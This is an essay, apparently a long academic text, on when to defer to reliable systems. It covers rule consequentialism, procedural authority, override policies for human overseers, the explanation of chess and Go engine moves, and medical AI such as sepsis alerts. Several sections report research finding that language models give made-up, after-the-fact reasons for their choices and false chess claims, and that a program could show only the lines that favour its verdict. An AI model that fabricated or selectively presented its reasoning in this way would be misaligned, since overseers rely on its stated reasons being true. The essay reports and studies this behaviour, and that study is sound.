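Rawls meant this argument, which judges a policy by its results and each decision by the policy, for rules that define a practice, as the rules of baseball define a strikeout. A batter can't get a fourth strike by arguing that it would be best on this occasion. Other rules only summarise experience. People adopt them after estimating how often they will give the correct decision, or because they would make more mistakes by judging for themselves, and set them aside in extraordinary cases. "Follow the system, because it is right 95% of the time" is clearly a rule of this kind, so the bank can't use Rawls's argument to rule out exceptions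 to it.

An institution can make such a rule part of a practice. Suppose a tennis tournament makes an electronic system's line calls final, and the system calls a ball out that was in. On Rawls's distinction, the umpire is justified in awarding the point because the rules require it, even though the call is false.

### The charge of rule worship

Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, argues that we should judge each act by its own consequences and treat moral rules as rules of thumb. He imagines a rule that gives the best results in 99% of cases. It is an excellent guide for anyone who lacks the time or impartiality to work out the consequences. But Smart calls it "superstitious rule-worship" to obey the rule when someone has worked them out, rightly trusts the calculation, and knows that breaking the rule this time will prevent some misery.

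His main example is the nautical almanac, whose tables help sailors find their position. Suppose the sun and planets behaved slightly irregularly, so that the tables were right only 99% of the time, while a long calculation always gave the correct position. Busy sailors would sensibly use the tables. But a navigator who had done the calculation and found that it contradicted the tables would be foolish to steer by the tables.

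Smart also asks why belonging to a class of acts that usually turn out best should count in favour of an act. He compares this to picking a man to play for Australia because all his brothers have. This is a good objection to the argument from reliability only when we have better evidence about the particular case. A selector who has never seen the man play has some reason to expect talent from that family, but after watching him for a season, the selector has much better evidence and the brothers hardly matter. Premise 3 draws the same distinction between cases with and without such evidence.

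Suikkanen (2024), in *Act and Rule Consequentialism*, lists rule worship among three well-known objections to theories that judge acts by rules. All three start from cases in which following the best rules has worse results than breaking them.

### Reasons to keep to the rule

People seldom know that they are in such a case. Smart himself accepts that a navigator who often makes mistakes may do better to trust the tables. If the tables are wrong 1% of the time and the navigator 3% of the time, independently, then when they disagree and one of them is right, the tables are right about three times out of four. Bias has the same effect as arithmetical mistakes. Smart's example is an unhappily married man who is considering divorce. He will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children, so he is more likely to reach the right decision if he doesn't try to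 calculate it.

Even accurate calculation can take more time than it is worth. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, describes someone choosing between two cheap bicycles for the journey to work. If he spends months researching them and loses 45 minutes every working day because he is still walking, he loses more than he could gain by choosing the better one. An overseer who rechecks everything a system produces may likewise use up the time the system was supposed to save.

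A policy may also lose its benefits if people reconsider each decision made under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* describes a society in which everyone calculates the overall good case by case and knows that others are biased in their own favour. People would fear that others would lie, steal or break promises whenever they had convinced themselves it was for the best. Philosophers disagree about whether trust would collapse in such a society.

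Smart tries to remove this consideration with a secret promise. A friend dying on a desert island makes him promise to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, Smart sees that a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows of the promise, so breaking it can't weaken anyone's trust. Smart thinks the rational act is to give the money to the hospital, though he admits he would probably keep the promise. Rawls had already discussed a similar promise, from a son to his dying father. He argued that if the practice allowed an exception here, nobody could ask for or give a promise of this kind, and people often want to. That is a good reason to have a strict practice, but Smart could accept it and still point out that the hospital would do more good with this particular sum.

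How much this matters for deference depends on who relies on the policy. A spectator who privately doubts 25.a4 upsets nobody's plans. But suppose a collision-warning system tells one pilot to climb and another to descend. If the first pilot overrides it and descends too, the aircraft may collide, even if descending would have been safe if the other pilot had done nothing. Smart can allow for this without giving rules any special status, because he treats a rule that people generally follow as evidence of what they will do.

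### Mistaken decisions that still bind

Institutions often claim authority even for their mistakes. If a jailer privately believes that a jury convicted an innocent man, most people think he still shouldn't unlock the cell. In *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority*, Estlund (1997) argues that a decision has authority if it comes from a fair procedure that does better than chance and is the most accurate of the procedures all reasonable citizens could accept. Fairness alone is not enough, because a coin flip is fair and nobody would feel bound by a verdict reached that way. Correctness can't be necessary either, because people would then have to obey only the correct decisions, and they disagree about which those are.

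Accuracy without that acceptance does not give anyone the right to rule. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) asks experts who claim this right, "what makes you boss?" He suggests that a jury system or a democracy has authority because it would be wrong to refuse consent to it if asked for it. He adds that this authority has limits.

Estlund's argument requires less of people than the argument from reliability does. An outvoted citizen must comply, but she may go on believing that the majority was wrong. Rousseau thought that losing the vote proved her mistaken. A theorem by Condorcet seems to support him. If 1,001 voters each have an independent 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. Estlund replies that the outvoted citizen has no better grounds for believing that the voters do better than chance than for believing that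 their decision was unjust. This reply is reasonable for voters, because nobody has measured their accuracy on questions of justice, but it would be a poor one for a chess engine with thousands of recorded wins.

Monaghan (2022), in *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism*, agrees that a good procedure can make some of its mistakes legitimate, but sets three stricter conditions. The procedure must be highly reliable, the mistake must not be predictable, and its mistakes must not fall mainly on one group.

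Monaghan imagines a court that decides guilt by flipping a weighted coin and is right 50.01% of the time, to show that beating chance is too low a standard. This is a little unfair to Estlund, who would reject the coin because a jury trial is more accurate. But if nothing better than the coin were available, Monaghan would say that obeying it might be useful but its verdicts would still have little or no legitimacy.

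He illustrates predictable failure with a Mercator world map. It reliably shows that Germany is larger than Belgium, but it makes Greenland look about as large as Africa because it enlarges land far from the equator. The map's good general record does not justify a belief about Greenland's size. Courts apply a similar principle when they overturn a conviction because the defendant's lawyer was incompetent.

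One could object that trials with competent lawyers and trials with incompetent ones are separate procedures, and that only the first kind is reliable. Monaghan answers with a version of the Single Case Problem. If every difference in reliability created a new procedure, each verdict would have its own, and only correct verdicts would be legitimate. He gives no rule for how finely to divide procedures.

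His condition about groups applies even to very accurate institutions. Suppose a court is right in 90% of cases, and all its mistakes are about members of a minority that makes up a tenth of defendants. The court is then wrong about every defendant from that minority. They can reasonably ask why they should obey a procedure that never works for them, and the court can't answer by citing its overall accuracy.

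### Three policies compared

If some failures are predictable, an overseer could follow the system except when there are signs that it may be wrong. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 95% of the time, while its overseer is right 85% of the time, whether or not the system is right. In 1,000 cases, always following the system gives 950 right answers, and always following the overseer gives 850.

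Now suppose a warning sign, such as a missing entry in the data, appears in 80% of the cases the system gets wrong and 10% of those it gets right. That is 40 of the 50 wrong cases and 95 of the 950 right ones. The system is right in only 70% of these 135 cases, so it is better for the overseer, who is right 85% of the time, to decide them. The overseer will get about 115 of them right, and the system will get 855 right among the cases without the sign, for a total of about 970.

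Even when the sign appears, the system's answer is more likely right than wrong. Switching helps because the system has become less accurate than the overseer. In general, it helps if

h/f > [s/(1 − s)] × [(1 − a)/a]

where s is the system's accuracy, a is the overseer's, h is the share of the system's wrong answers that come with the sign, and f is the share of its right answers that do. With these figures, the sign must be at least 3.4 times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. Here it is eight times as common, but small changes can make switching worse than never switching:

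| Policy | Right answers in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always follow the overseer | 850 |
| Always follow the system | 950 |
| Switch to the overseer when the sign appears | 970 |
| Switch, but the sign appears in 30% of the cases the system gets right | 941 |
| Switch, but the overseer is right in only 65% of cases with the sign | 943 |
| Switch, and also override a fifth of the other disagreements | 946 |

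An overseer may well be less accurate when the warning sign appears, because missing data make a case harder for people too. The last row quantifies the worry about reopening decisions. In cases without the sign, the overseer and the system disagree about 137 times, and the overseer is right in only eight or nine of them. Overriding the system in a fifth of these disagreements loses about 24 right answers overall, more than the 20 gained by using the warning sign. An overseer who treats every disagreement as a warning sign is back to 850 right answers.

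Overrides are safest when they depend on a sign that overseers are unlikely to see when it isn't there, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example. The best policy depends on the system's 95% success rate, but also on how accurate the overseers are and how well they keep to the rule.

### After the decision turns out to be wrong

An overseer who switches only when the sign appears will follow the system in all 865 cases without the sign, and the system is wrong in 10 of them. These ten mistakes don't undermine the claim that the policy was right, because the comparison already counted them. That claim would be in doubt if a better policy had been available or, on Monaghan's view, if the mistakes regularly fell on the same people.

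The overseer is probably blameless too. Smart imagines a man who saves a stranger from drowning in a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938, and the stranger turns out to be Hitler. Judged by its consequences, the rescue was wrong, but Smart would praise the rescuer because praise encourages a disposition that usually does good. If the effects of blaming people were all that mattered, however, we could have to blame them for following the procedure our own theory recommended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this paradoxical and says it is more reasonable to blame people for doing what the best procedure forbids, whatever the outcome. By that standard, an overseer who carelessly ignored the warning sign deserves blame even if the system happened to be right.

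Following a policy does not always excuse an act. Rawls notes that utilitarians would want every practice to allow an exception when the consequences of following it would be extremely severe. A nurse who hands over 60 painkillers because the hospital's rule is to follow the doctor's instructions bears some blame.

Without the warning sign, the system had about a 99% chance of being right, so following it was a good decision in the sense that it had the higher expected value. The decision was bad when judged by its outcome and by comparison with the other answer.

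A decision can have a lower expected value than the alternative even when the policy behind it is right. Suppose the bank forbids overrides because its staff would use them too freely, reducing its right answers from 950 to 946. A clerk sees the warning sign and thinks the customer will repay, but the system predicts she won't. The clerk is right in about 70% of such disagreements (34 of 48), so the refusal has only about a 30% chance of being correct. The bank's policy may still be the best it can enforce, and the clerk, who can't override the system and reports the problem, may have done nothing wrong. But given what the clerk knew, refusing the loan was probably a mistake, and the customer can say so without disputing the policy or the clerk's conduct.

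## What a good record does not explain about a decision

Suppose the bank's system correctly refuses another customer, who would not have repaid. She may accept the decision because of the system's record and still ask what was wrong with her application. The record doesn't contain the answer, which she will need if she wants to qualify next year. Chess players are often in her position. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes Viswanathan Anand as saying that people can still disagree with engines but "have lost the ability to explain why".

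### Evidence that a move is good and what makes it good

The engine's choice is evidence that 25.a4 is a good move, but the move is good because of where the pieces stand and what each side can do next. It would have been just as good if nobody had run an engine during the game. Similarly, a thermometer reading of 39 degrees is evidence of a fever, but the patient would have the fever even if nobody had measured it.

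A strong engine chooses a move because of facts about the position that also make the move good. Its choice is therefore evidence, and someone may reasonably rely on it to believe that the move is good. But the facts about the position, not the engine's choice, explain why the move is good.

A few judgements turn out right partly because the person making them affects the outcome, as when a physician spread typhoid to the patients he predicted would get it. An engine that analyses someone else's game does not affect the position.

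Even a perfect record would not explain why a particular decision is right. A chess tablebase is never wrong about the endgames it covers, but a player who looks up a move there can be certain that it wins and still have no idea why the king should move left rather than right.

An explanation of a chess program's move can be about the move's merit or about why the program chose it. The two usually overlap, but not always. A bug explains why Deep Blue moved its rook to d1 in 1997, but not whether the move was good. A grandmaster may correctly explain that an engine's move is strong because it creates a passed pawn, even if nothing in the engine's calculation corresponds to that idea. Players mostly want to understand a move's merit. For someone deciding whether to rely on the program again, it is more useful to know why the program chose the move, because a bad reason for one choice may affect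 later ones.

### Why this move and not another

People who ask why a chess move is good usually have another move in mind. Gukesh played 25.f4, so he would want to know what 25.a4 achieves that 25.f4 does not. The answer would be a contrastive explanation, an account of why one option was chosen over, or is better than, a named alternative.

"It leads to a win" is a poor explanation of why the engine chose a move. If four of the 30 legal moves in a position win, the statement is true of all four, so it can't explain why the engine chose one over the others. If only one move wins, the statement does set that move apart, but the player still has to ask why the others fail. "The engine chose it, and the engine usually wins" explains even less, because someone could have said the same in support of 25.f4 if the engine had displayed that move instead.

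*How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable* (Park, 2022) quotes the Go researchers Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, who say that a Go program cannot explain its moves beyond an estimated chance of winning and possibly a score. These numbers let a player compare moves. If one move has a 60% chance of winning and another 50%, a player who chose the second learns that it was worse by 10 percentage points, but not what to look for next time. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen add that a program's suggestion helps people most when they could have thought of the idea themselves but missed a key move later in the sequence.

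A system's good record can't show what would have changed a particular decision. A lender gives this kind of explanation when it tells an applicant that she needed €200 more income to get the loan.

A record also does not help with the next position. If someone had told Gukesh that the engine recommended 25.a4, he would have learned that there was probably a good answer to the reply g6. He might then have looked for longer, but he would still have had to find that answer.

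*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a better explanation. In one position, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, moved it to g5 instead. Black attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3.

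The pawn move has weakened the protection around Black's king, so the detour is not the waste of time it appears to be. A few moves later White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and has the better position. Without the pawn on h6, White would be losing after the same sacrifice. This explanation compares the move with a specific alternative and identifies the difference between them. It also shows what would have changed the choice, since the detour would have no purpose if the pawn already stood on h6, and it prepares White for the next few moves. It explains why the move is good, although the researchers needed AlphaZero's calculations to work this out.

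### Plans that survive an unexpected reply

Cui and colleagues tested whether written explanations help players in the positions that come next. They used Stockfish to find the best moves in chess puzzles against several replies, and a language model to describe the plan. A solver read the description and played the puzzle. At each of the opponent's turns, the researchers tried up to three strong replies and continued with the one the solver handled worst. They scored the final position by its estimated chance of winning.

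OpenAI's language model o3 scored 62% when solving the puzzles without help. A list of each puzzle's themes, such as "fork" or "king safety", made no real difference (61%), but a written plan raised the score to 81%. After the language model that wrote the descriptions had criticised and revised them, o3 scored 85%, the same as when it received the full tree of moves. So a correct theme may be too vague to act on, but a good written description can preserve most of what a player needs.

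Cui and colleagues also recruited 30 university students to solve puzzles from a chess book with the book's explanations, explanations by o3, or no explanations. The best possible score was 72%.

| Explanation | Opponent plays the engine's top reply | Opponent plays the most awkward of three replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 44% |
| From the book | 57% | 53% |
| By the language model | 60% | 51% |

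Both kinds of explanation helped. The language model's were slightly better when the opponent played the expected moves, and the book's when the opponent didn't, but these differences were small compared with the variation between players. The explanations concern the merit of the moves, as Stockfish evaluates it, and don't describe how Stockfish produced its evaluations.

### What a program can show and what it can't

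One could object that people should often stop asking for such explanations, because a lot of good judgement is not legible, meaning that others cannot follow and check its steps. AlphaGo's search is easy to show, since it consists of sequences of positions that anyone can play through on a board. But AlphaGo also relies on neural networks, which estimate how promising a position is, much as a player's intuition does. Each estimate draws on a huge number of games and is extremely difficult to trace back to particular ones. People could therefore follow part of AlphaGo's reasoning, but probably not the most important part.

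If its designers insisted on a justification, AlphaGo could search for lines of play that support the network's evaluation. Suppose the network favours Black, and Black wins 60 of 100 sampled lines. The program could display three of those wins and omit the 40 losses. The three lines would be genuine and might convince an onlooker, but they would give only a superficial idea of why the network favoured Black.

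People do something similar when they reach a conclusion by intuition and then produce an argument for it. If someone refutes the argument, they often keep the conclusion, because it never depended on the argument. This may be right if the intuition comes from long experience, even though it can look like stubbornness. Giving in may be worse, since it means abandoning a sound judgement only because they defended it badly. Demanding reasons could also weaken decisions. A Go master who had to play the moves he could best justify to a beginner would play much worse.

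On this view, experts should say when they are relying on intuition and describe the experience behind it, for example by mentioning that they played Go at the national level. This gives the listener an argument from reliability, with some support for premise 1 and a hint about premise 2.

The full search tree is far too big for anyone to read. Defenders of search can reply that a program can cut the tree down to a few readable lines, which nobody knows how to do with a network. But someone has to choose which lines to keep, so the evidence from the search may be selective too.

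A learner can reduce the worry that a chess engine shows only favourable examples by choosing which moves to test. Players who don't understand the solution to a puzzle often try their own move against an engine until they see what goes wrong, perhaps that a bishop covers a key square. Answering these moves takes more computation than just playing well, and the learner still has to work out the general lesson.

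Another objection is that Go masters are an unusually easy case. They have played and won many games, so others can check their skill, and they have had plenty of feedback to learn from. Kahneman and Klein require such feedback before they trust an intuition. Where such feedback is missing, explicit arguments are one of the few things outsiders can check, so giving them up would be unwise.

People may also switch standards when it suits them. Someone whose reasoning looks thin cites their record, and if critics point out that the record is poor, replies that past mistakes don't refute the present argument. Either reply can be fair, since a good record can support an unexplained claim and someone who is often wrong can still make a good argument. But a person who is free to use both never has to concede anything, so it helps to ask them beforehand which one they are relying on.

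### Whether explaining weakens play

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes a program, QUEEN, that bears on the claim that giving reasons makes a player weaker. QUEEN connects a small language model to Leela, a chess network that plays at a nearly superhuman level without any search. It recommends a move, predicts how the game will continue and explains both in prose. Its estimated rating on the chess site Lichess is 2697, close to a typical grandmaster's 2730 but lower than Leela's. Bhaskar and colleagues think QUEEN is weaker than Leela because Leela's knowledge is hard to put into words.

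This fits the claim but is not a clean test of it, because QUEEN and Leela differ in more than whether they have to explain their moves. Learning to explain also seems to have made QUEEN stronger. In each round of training, QUEEN analysed the positions after its most promising moves, and another language model combined the analyses into an explanation of the current position. The researchers used Stockfish to discard the worse explanations and trained QUEEN on the rest. Seven rounds raised its rating by 915 points.

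*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (Harini S I, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison between two trained versions of a language model that could consult a chess network. One version received a short text listing the network's top moves with their probabilities and values. The other received the same text and also the network's internal activity, translated into a form the language model could process. The second version did better on tasks such as predicting human moves and writing commentary. Its lead grew during training and remained when the model was enlarged from 4 to 14 billion parameters.

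Harini S I and colleagues call this loss "verbalization debt". The loss is good evidence that an ordinary summary omits useful information. It doesn't show that words could never convey that information, because a longer or better text might have closed some of the gap. The claim about the Go master is plausible, but neither study tested whether an expert plays worse when someone asks for reasons.

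### Reasons made up afterwards

A chess program that explains its moves could choose the move first and then invent a reason. Bhaskar and colleagues worried that QUEEN might copy the choice of the chess engine Leela and attach an explanation. They tested QUEEN on 1,000 positions that each had at least five nearly equal best moves, and it chose a different move from Leela in 538 of them. So QUEEN doesn't just copy Leela, but its stated reasons may still have played no part in its choices.

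In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) tested the link between explanations and choices more directly by asking language models to solve 200 endgame puzzles and explain their answers. She then removed every explicit mention of a move from GPT-4.1-mini's explanations and asked the model to guess, from the position and the remaining text, which move each explanation supported. It guessed the move it had originally chosen in 38–40% of cases, depending on the style of explanation, and the correct solution in only 6–9%.

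These explanations therefore fit the program's choice much better than the best move. But GPT-4.1-mini may have guessed its own moves partly because it would have chosen them again from the position alone. Two other models guessed those moves correctly in only 6–10% of cases, and in a smaller test the explanations improved their guesses only slightly over seeing the board alone.

Parfenova also gave a model explanations that belonged to other puzzles. For two of the three explanation styles, the correct move was then 16 and 18 percentage points less likely to be among the model's top three. A plausible explanation can mislead even when it is about a different position. The exact figures may not apply to current models, which are much stronger than those in the study.

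*TriEx* (2026) compared the reasons language models gave for their poker bets with facts such as the odds on offer. The models invented justifications much more often in the later, more complex stages of a hand. If this holds more generally, stated reasons are least trustworthy in the complicated cases where people most want them. Both studies are about the program's choice, and even an accurate account of a choice may describe a bad move.

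### Features that hold in new positions

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) tested explanations of why a move is good. They took 100 positions from master games in which Stockfish's best move kept a modest advantage and a weaker move lost it. They used Stockfish to play out several continuations after each move. They then gave a language model four positions that followed the better move and four that followed the weaker one, and asked it to name features found only in the first group and to write each as a short program that returns true or false for any position.

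Many features separate two small groups by accident. In one case, "Black has a pawn on d6" fitted the examples but had little to do with why one side was better. Press and Golubev therefore tested each feature on 24 new positions. Eight came after the better move, eight after the weaker one, and eight after the better move and a later mistake that lost the advantage. The last group looks very similar to the first, so it exposes accidental features. They scored each feature by its accuracy in the group where it was least accurate.

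Current language models did badly when Press and Golubev simply asked them for features. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 6.2%. For one position, Fable 5's feature was that White had a queen on d1 and Black had a queen on a5. This was true of the examples the model had seen, but also of all eight positions in which White had lost the advantage, so the feature scored zero.

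Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, first looks for features that matter in general. A language model proposes features one at a time, and the program checks each against 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. Being ahead in material, for example, is true of 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. BinProp keeps a feature if it is more common in winning positions and doesn't overlap too much with a better one. To explain a particular move, it picks features that are both useful in general and a good fit for the positions that follow. This raised Fable 5's average to 29.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 20.5%.

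That is a large improvement on a low base. A feature decided by a coin toss for each position would score about 35% on average. Real features can score lower because similar positions tend to share them, and a feature true of all 24 positions scores zero. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for measuring how often an explanation is right.

An empty explanation can also pass the test. The feature "Stockfish thinks this side has an advantage" would separate the groups almost perfectly but explain nothing. BinProp avoids this by forbidding features that rely on an engine. The same restriction would rule out "the engine chose it" as an explanation.

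Fifteen titled players then compared explanations by BinProp with ones the same language models gave when simply asked. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices. This is weak evidence, because the 95% confidence interval, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes an even split. Players who judged the same pair of explanations also agreed with each other only 63% of the time.

Press and Golubev say their test measures how well an idea separates good positions from bad ones, not whether it matches the engine's reasoning. A player could learn something true about chess from these explanations without learning anything about how Stockfish works.

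### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the activity of AlphaZero's network, although the network was not trained on human games. This gives some evidence of how the program works, but AlphaZero may not use every concept that researchers can detect in its network.

Schut and colleagues looked in AlphaZero for concepts that people did not already have. AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers searched for patterns in these numbers that were stronger along the line AlphaZero chose than along worse lines it had considered. To test whether a pattern was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified it, then checked whether this version chose the same moves as the stronger version in new examples. This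 test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped patterns they could reconstruct equally well from human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, though one only went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15.

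Schut and colleagues note that the second set of puzzles may have been easier, or that the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves. They had checked that the weaker program learned more from these concepts than from random positions, but they did not make the same comparison for the grandmasters.

An answer also counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The experiment therefore shows that the grandmasters became better at predicting the program's choices. To conclude that they found better moves, we have to assume AlphaZero was right, which again relies on the argument from reliability.

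Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were, and Schut and colleagues admit that their own descriptions may not fully capture them. The grandmasters may have gained a new intuition that they could not put into words. That would make them stronger players, but they might be no better at explaining their moves. By contrast, anyone who knows the rules can follow the explanation of the bishop's detour to g5 and check the lines.

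### False claims in chess commentary

Language models can produce an explanation for any chess move, so their explanations have to be checked for accuracy. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked six models to comment on moves in 325 positions. They split each commentary into small claims, such as "the queen attacks the bishop on b4", and had a language model check each claim with chess software.

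GPT-5.4 made false claims 22.0% of the time without access to chess software and 9.2% with it. Smaller open-weight models were wrong in more than 40% of their claims. The true rates may be higher, because human players who reviewed a sample confirmed most of the errors the checker found but also found errors in many of the claims it had accepted.

Mistakes like these are hard to notice in fluent prose. Hebbar and colleagues describe a commentary that an earlier automatic judge had scored 4.9 out of 5, even though two of its three main claims contained errors.

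A commentary can be true and still leave out important ideas. For 125 of the positions, Hebbar and colleagues had lists of the ideas that expert annotators considered important. The best model covered only 60.9% of these, even with chess software. GPT-5.4 covered about 44% with or without the software, although the software removed more than half of its false claims. Expert annotators may overlook good ideas too, so these figures may understate how well the models did. But access to correct facts doesn't ensure that a model will pick out the ones that make a move good.

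Playing strength doesn't ensure accurate explanations either. On tactical puzzles, QUEEN's recommended move avoided a serious mistake 91.6% of the time, compared with 81.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But QUEEN scored only 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly, compared with 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned these scores and may have favoured its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that QUEEN sometimes describes tactical patterns that aren't there. A player looking for the better move should therefore have asked QUEEN, but might have been misled by its explanation.

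## Medical AI: whether accuracy is enough without an explanation

Doctors may have to choose between a system that is more often right and one whose reasons they can follow. Suppose a hospital computer warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. The doctor has to decide quickly whether to act on the warning and may have no way of finding out what triggered it.

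### A sepsis alert at a new hospital

One of the most widely used alerts of this kind is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic, which supplies patient record software to US hospitals. The model calculates a risk score from the data in a patient's record. Researchers usually test such scores by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

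Epic tested the first version of its sepsis model at three sites and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies with 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests at different hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

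A doctor cannot tell from an AUROC alone how likely an alert is to be right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. Where Epic developed the model, it flags 70% of the patients with sepsis and 20% of the others. That makes 35 correct alerts and 190 false ones, so a flagged patient has about a 16% chance of having sepsis. At a new hospital, the model flags 50% of the patients with sepsis and 30% of the others, and the chance falls to about 8%. These rates are invented, but they correspond to AUROCs of about 0.83 and 0.65.

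In this example the model classifies about 80% of patients correctly at the first hospital and 69% at the second. A hospital that cited its rate to defend an alert would be using the wrong figure, as the bank did when it cited its system's overall accuracy to defend a rejected loan.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. That is much better, but results still varied a lot between institutions. Staff also received a great many alerts, and most were probably still false, because their reported predictive value was low.

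### Treatments that nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors may rely on an opaque system if careful tests show that it works. Medicine already does this with treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood.

Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. London contrasts medicine with bridge building, where engineers know enough about the causes to explain their decisions. He thinks that where such knowledge is missing, choosing a simpler but less accurate model leads to deaths, and he calls a blanket preference for simple models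 a "lethal prejudice".

Critics often cite a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed intensive care could have sent home asthma patients who needed that care. Rich Caruana and his fellow researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

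London replies that the prediction was right for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had tested it on. Premise 2 fails in that case. His reply is sound, but the staff have to notice that they are about to make this mistake, which is easier with a model they can read.

The comparison with drugs has a weakness too. A doctor who doesn't know how aspirin works can still say that this patient should take it because she has a headache and aspirin relieves headaches. With an opaque alert, the doctor may not know which facts about the patient led to it. London's comparison with clinical judgement is closer, because doctors constantly adjust treatments for a patient's age or other illnesses and often can't say exactly how they weighed these factors.

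London's standard is also stricter than much current practice. He wants regulators to limit each system to tasks for which researchers have validated it, and he wants trials that compare patients' outcomes with those under usual care. The study of Epic's second version notes that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. Even accurate predictions may not help patients. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) mentions an alert for kidney injury that did well on past records but made patients' outcomes worse when a hospital used it.

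### Computational reliabilism

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) presents a theory that supports this reliance on testing. The paper is about computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to follow. Under its theory, computational reliabilism, a belief is justified if it results from a reliable simulation, even if nobody can check the steps. The theory is a version of Goldman's reliabilism, so it also faces the generality problem.

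Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to algorithms in general. Someone is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and a reliable algorithm is one that produces true outputs most of the time. Like Alston, he means a tendency and not a tally of past results. People can't observe a tendency directly, so they have to look for signs of it, which he calls reliability indicators. He distinguishes three kinds:

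| Kind of indicator | What it covers | Example for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, error rates, data handling, upkeep | Its AUROC and share of false alerts at this hospital |
| Scientific practice | Fit with established concepts and expert knowledge | Whether its developers used an accepted definition of sepsis |
| Social construction of reliability | Debate, testing and acceptance by the communities concerned | Whether independent researchers have confirmed its results |

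Durán illustrates why accuracy is not enough with a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 ID photos. It separated people who had convictions or were wanted by the police from everyone else with an AUROC of 0.954. Durán treats this as about 95% correct classifications, although AUROC does not measure the share of classifications that are correct. He mainly argues that who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, so the network gives no scientific grounds for calling anyone a criminal because of their face. Someone who cares only about accuracy could answer that the test measured the wrong thing, since a conviction is not the same as a crime, but recognizing this takes knowledge from outside the test.

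The indicators can conflict. Many hospitals adopted Epic's first model, which might suggest acceptance, but independent evaluations found that it performed poorly. Durán leaves open how to weigh such conflicts. Here the evaluations should clearly count for more, since a hospital may adopt an alert simply because it comes with its record software.

He also accepts that a system may be reliable in only one setting. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. This doesn't prove that Watson was wrong, since the local doctors may have been, but its record in America could not establish that it was right in those countries.

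An indicator supports a belief about a single output only indirectly. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) attribute reliability to the process, as Goldman does. They say that reliability provides defeasible reasons, which further evidence can outweigh. In the argument from reliability, the indicators support premises 1 and 2 but leave premise 3 open.

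Durán's definition also needs care when some of a system's outputs are more reliable than others. The imaginary alert system is correct for 80% of patients at the first hospital, so it produces true outputs most of the time. That doesn't justify a doctor in believing that each patient with an alert has sepsis, because 84% of them don't. The doctor is justified in believing that such a patient has about a 16% risk, which may still be a good reason to order a blood test.

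### Systems that change after testing

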